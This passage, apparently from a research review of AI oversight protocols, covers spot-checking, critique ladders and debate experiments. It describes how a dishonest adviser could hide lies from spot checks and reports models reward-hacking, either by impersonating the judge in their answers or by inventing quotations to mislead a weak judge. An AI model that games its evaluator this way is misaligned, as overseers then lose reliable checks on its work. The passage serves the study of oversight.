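Each single-adviser method has an advantage over the other. The recursive protocol needs only an agreed rule for combining parts, and Alice can invent the parts as she goes. Chen and colleagues' method needs an explicit procedure, fixed at the start, which Alice carries out in full. But it requires only the whole computation to be robust, not each step.

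They think robustness is a natural condition when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that needs every answer to be right would mean little. They suggest adding redundancy, such as taking the majority view of several people. This works less well for the contract review, where all 80,200 checks must pass. If 101 lawyers vote on each check, 51 false answers out of 8.1 million are enough to hide one harmful clause. Spot checks would find one of these answers about once in 159,000 attempts, so it would be cheaper to ask one lawyer about every check. Redundancy protects the review against lawyers' random mistakes, but a dishonest Alice can still concentrate her lies on one clause.

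The image-classifier test by Guan and colleagues used much more robust conclusions. They selected images whose majority verdict would stay the same if up to an eighth of the initial verdicts changed, and the share that could change was typically about 0.3. That explains why about 76 queries were enough. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Why the sample has to be secret

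Spot checks fail if Alice knows in advance which entries the judge will check, because she can answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. In a live exchange, the judge can choose the entries after Alice has committed to her answers. Choosing after she commits is harder if she must produce a single finished proof that anyone can check later.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, build such proofs for robust computations that use limited memory. The judge holds a secret key that conceals which answers will be checked, and Alice can update her proof after each step of a long task without seeing the key. They also prove a limit on checking without secrecy. Suppose the procedure asks Q questions about an input and reports the majority answer. If the checking rule is public and involves no random choices, and the public set-up data is much shorter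 than the input, the checker can't work with far fewer than Q questions, however long the proof is.

### Opening the black box a little

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concludes that a protocol can get past the sensitivity barrier only by relaxing the black-box assumption. Chen and colleagues show how much one such relaxation can achieve. They assume that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and that the judge can query the oracle at any point in a large number system, including points that correspond to no real question.

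Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is her i-th question and F(i) is the answer, and proves that these answers lead to her conclusion. The judge then picks a random point u and checks that F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u). If F gave false answers, the two sides of this equation would be different polynomials of limited degree. Such polynomials agree at only a few points, so one query would almost certainly expose her, whether or not the conclusion is robust.

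A standard construction can extend a database to such a polynomial, but a lawyer's opinions can't be extended this way because G(u) is usually not a contract. The sum-check fails on human judgement for the same reason. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough. It also raises the possibility that Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since his random draws don't use his ability to solve the same problems she can.

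## Experiments with critique chains, single advisers and debates

No experiment can show that a format reaches NP or PSPACE, because a computer could answer any finite set of test questions by looking up the answers in a list. Experimenters also measure the average accuracy of people and models that miss things, not worst-case accuracy under optimal play.

Experiments can test whether a judge does better with more levels of critique, or when an adviser faces an opponent. They can also test the proofs' assumptions that a critic looking for a flaw will find it and that the judge will recognise it.

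### Critiques of critiques written by people

Wen and colleagues tested a critique ladder with people at every level. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Each of the five tasks had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

At level C1, a person read two other people's answers and reasoning, then gave their own answer. At C2, a person read two C1 critiques and the original answers, and at C3, a person read two C2 critiques and everything before them. Nobody had a side to defend, so this setup was closest to a neutral ladder. Unlike a neutral ladder, though, it didn't tempt people to persuade, because the guidelines asked for clear reasoning instead.

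A C2 verdict takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the C2 critique. To test whether the extra work alone explained any improvement, Wen and colleagues spent the same effort on majority votes of five answers or of three C1 critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Task | One answer | C1 | C2 | Vote of five answers | Vote of three C1 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
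| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Two of the tasks also had a C3 level. It reached 93.8 per cent in mathematics and 67.2 per cent in English, while the best votes using equal effort reached 91.2 and 63.3. The critics did more than follow the majority of the verdicts in front of them, which would have given 81.3 per cent at C2 in mathematics. They also took no longer, despite having more to read. In English, the average time per question fell from 18.4 minutes for an answer to 14.2 minutes for C3.

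One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the rise from C2 to C3 in mathematics amounts to two questions. The comparison with votes also suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking the answers at all, and that the second level adds less than the first. Averaged over the five tasks, a vote of three C1 critiques beats a vote of five answers by about 3 points. Replacing the critique vote with a single C2 verdict gains another 1.6 points, or one question.

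The result that extra neutral levels leave the complexity class unchanged assumes optimal players, so the gains in the table are consistent with it. These annotators got half the English questions wrong, which left a second reader many errors to correct.

### People judging a model's critiques

Wen and colleagues then used harder questions. A language model answered them, criticised its own answers and criticised those critiques, and a person judged the latest pair of messages. They used the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The table gives the percentage of human verdicts that were correct.

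| Test and model | Person answers alone | Person judges answers (C1) | Person judges C1 critiques (C2) | Person judges C2 critiques (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

If each test again had 64 questions, C3 is one to three questions lower than C2 in three of the four rows and five questions higher in the fourth. With so few questions, this doesn't establish that a third level hurts, but it also doesn't support the idea that evaluation keeps getting easier as levels are added.

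The large jump after the first column comes partly from the model's greater knowledge. It is fairer to compare people with the model messages they read. People scored higher than those messages in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 8.6 points, and slightly lower in the other two. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that people can supervise a model that outperforms them. However, the model's messages were not meant to mislead anyone, and a model rewarded for persuading the judge might write very different critiques.

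### Models that agree with wrong answers

When models filled every level, the critiques rarely improved on the original answers. To find the cause, Wen and colleagues sorted the critic's verdicts by whether the two messages it had read were correct. The results for Qwen2.5-14B follow.

| Level | Both messages right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
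| C2 | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| C3 | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When the two messages disagreed, the critic did little better than chance. When both were wrong, it almost never found the right answer. Another model, Gemma2 9B, was more independent at first. When both answers were wrong, it was right 13.6 per cent of the time at C1, but only 2.7 per cent at C3.

An opposed ladder gets its power from treating a critic's failure to object as evidence, but these critics would have supplied almost no evidence, because they were nearly as likely to approve after two wrong answers as after two right ones. Wen and colleagues point out that their method, unlike debate, is not a zero-sum game, since the judge can reject both sides or accept an answer on which everyone agrees. These options are of little use to a critic that cannot tell when everyone is wrong. Wen and colleagues also suggest training models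 to find errors instead of merely combining earlier verdicts.

Both models date from 2024 and are small by later standards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), newer models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems alone checked answers correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time.

### Critics in larger systems

Researchers have tested a single level of critique by a model for longer. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for computer code. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that critics also invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Critics may therefore improve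 with scale and still not keep up with the answers they have to check.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls the method Shao and colleagues (2025) used for training on mathematical proofs debate-like, because one model critiques a proof and another critiques that critique. The two levels of critique make it a ladder, which is opposed if each critic is rewarded only for overturning the message before it. If each critic is instead rewarded for matching a grade that experts have already given, neither has a side. The experts' grades then take the place of an opponent, but they are available only for proofs that people can already assess.

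### Debate against a single adviser

Experiments on opposition usually compare debate with consultancy. In early ones, judges answered questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not make human judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

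Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, hid the story from the judge, who saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the wrong verdicts under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, as dishonest debaters had done in the early debates about physics. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, found a similar advantage for debate when language models argued about hidden texts.

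When the judge can't see the text, an opponent can help by quoting the passage that the other side left out. This advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, though by a smaller margin, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

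These studies also made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, which affects the result as much as the lack of an opponent does. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher recalls an AI judge that accepted the adviser's answer about 90 per cent of the time. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, it would score 50 per cent when the adviser was wrong in half the cases. If the adviser could choose its own answer and chose correctly three times out of four, the same judge would score 70 per cent. The low score would then come from the assignment of sides and would be little evidence of how well a single adviser would serve a client.

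*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and also trained the debaters. The judge again could not see the text. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate. According to the talk, this did not happen to a significant degree with any of the other formats tested.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for all five types of judge. The most accurate judges were language models playing particular people, with personas the debaters knew. They were correct 78.5 per cent of the time.

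Carro and colleagues asked people for their beliefs before and after they heard the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy, in which people could question a single adviser.

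The difference between the formats is less certain than it appears from these figures. Random guessing between two statements gives 50 per cent, and the debate group began well below that, so guessing again at random would have raised its score. The statistically significant result is the change within the debate group. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in five if each group had about 100 of the 507 participants in the five human experiments.

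Language models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their verdicts. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. On diverse panels, the reverse was true. So in open discussion, the truth does not always have the advantage it has in the theory of debate.

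### Whether a rebuttal helps

Elasky and colleagues tested whether messages after the first critique help in practice. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, in which the solver works out a rule for transforming grids. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. This setup resembled a neutral ladder because the critic could take either position, but the researchers did not train the models on the rewards. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic, so no model had to defend an answer it had judged incorrect.

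The table shows the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked under consultancy | Judge checked under debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
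| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking the solution. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the proofs assume the same two conditions that the successful pairings met.

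The gains came from the first critique. Removing the later speeches left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairings unchanged and made no measurable difference to accuracy. A wrong program can usually be disproved briefly, by giving an input on which it fails, so tasks of this kind don't require a long debate and can't show its value. The result is therefore compatible with the proofs, in which longer debates settle harder questions.

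For the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation explained the gain from a critic by giving the judge a second adviser instead. The second adviser did not match that gain. This fits the result that adding players with a shared goal does not raise the complexity of a written ladder above NP, although a second adviser could still have helped a fallible judge in practice.

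Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that the value of a rebuttal depends on the task. As a substitute for training, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then favoured the messages that the judge scored best for the side that wrote them. The critic gained whatever the proposer lost, so this was an opposed ladder of up to three messages.

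Without a critic, selecting programs by the judge's score lowered accuracy, because the judge scored some wrong programs highly. Adding a critique countered this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, even compared with letting the proposer reason for longer. The rebuttal lowered accuracy on mathematical proofs in Lean, where the longer reasoning worked better. The main results cover only 28 questions, partly because the model calls cost about $500 per question.

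Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference compared with using any critique. Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that a stronger critic is useless, because its method can't detect small gains and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to need one.

### Training both sides

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and its effect over thousands of training steps may differ from its effect on a fixed model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems like those in a high-school competition. The same model played both sides, and the judge was a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. The correct answers were used only to measure the results.

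The experiment compared three formats:

- Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides.
- Alice also replies to Bob before the judge decides.

If a fraction r of the judge's votes favoured Alice, she received r and Bob received 1 − r. The formats are therefore a single adviser's written argument, an opposed ladder with one critique (also a two-move debate) and an opposed ladder with two critiques (also a three-move debate).

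Training Alice alone led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. She began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her answers contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Her best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the experimenters trained her directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest. It matters more that her accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

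Alice's reply to Bob brought no benefit with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge the reply helped, and the three-message format was nearly as accurate as the two-message format with the normal judge. In this case, lengthening the chain worked as intended in theory, by letting a judge that probably could not solve the problem rely on players that could.

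However, Bob often misled the weakened judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the question. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that an honest Alice can always defeat a false objection. Even with the normal judge, Bob won almost every debate in early runs because long critiques impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

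Instructions influenced Bob's behavior much less than rewards did. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious errors, while another told him to argue as strongly as possible against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both. A designer therefore can't make an opposed critic neutral by asking it to be fair.

Rewarding the critic for the truth also proved difficult. In a separate test with known answers, Bob was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He made slow progress, though he learned to classify solutions accurately when that was his only task. In the proofs, a player who knows where a flaw lies can always show it to the judge, but in this experiment, getting the judge to accept the correct verdict was a separate skill from knowing it.

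These results and Arcadia Alignment's suggest different answers about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that a trained Alice has thousands of steps to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while Arcadia Alignment only selected among answers its model would already have written.

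### Changing only the rewards

None of these experiments changes only the critics' rewards while keeping the messages, questions and judge the same. Wen et al. and Elasky et al. used critics without assigned sides but did not train them. Kenton et al. trained critics with opposed rewards, and their two prompts for Bob changed his instructions but not his reward. The studies also used different questions and judges, so comparing their scores would not show which kind of ladder works best.

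The missing experiment would train one model to write an answer and three critiques under shared-goal, neutral and opposed rewards, with a single adviser for comparison. It would need questions with no short proof of either answer, because a single message might otherwise settle them and hide any difference between the setups. Counting problems would be suitable if the judge could inspect only one item and the experimenters could compute the total. Based on the proofs, shared-goal and neutral critics should add little on such questions, however many there are, while opposed critics should help more as the chain of critiques gets longer.

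The experiment would also have to be much larger than the one with 64 questions per task. If accuracy is around 75 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two reward schemes requires about 3,300 independent verdicts for each scheme. Language models could give that many verdicts cheaply, but Carro and colleagues found that people and models respond differently to the same kind of debate, so a result from model judges would still need to be checked with people.
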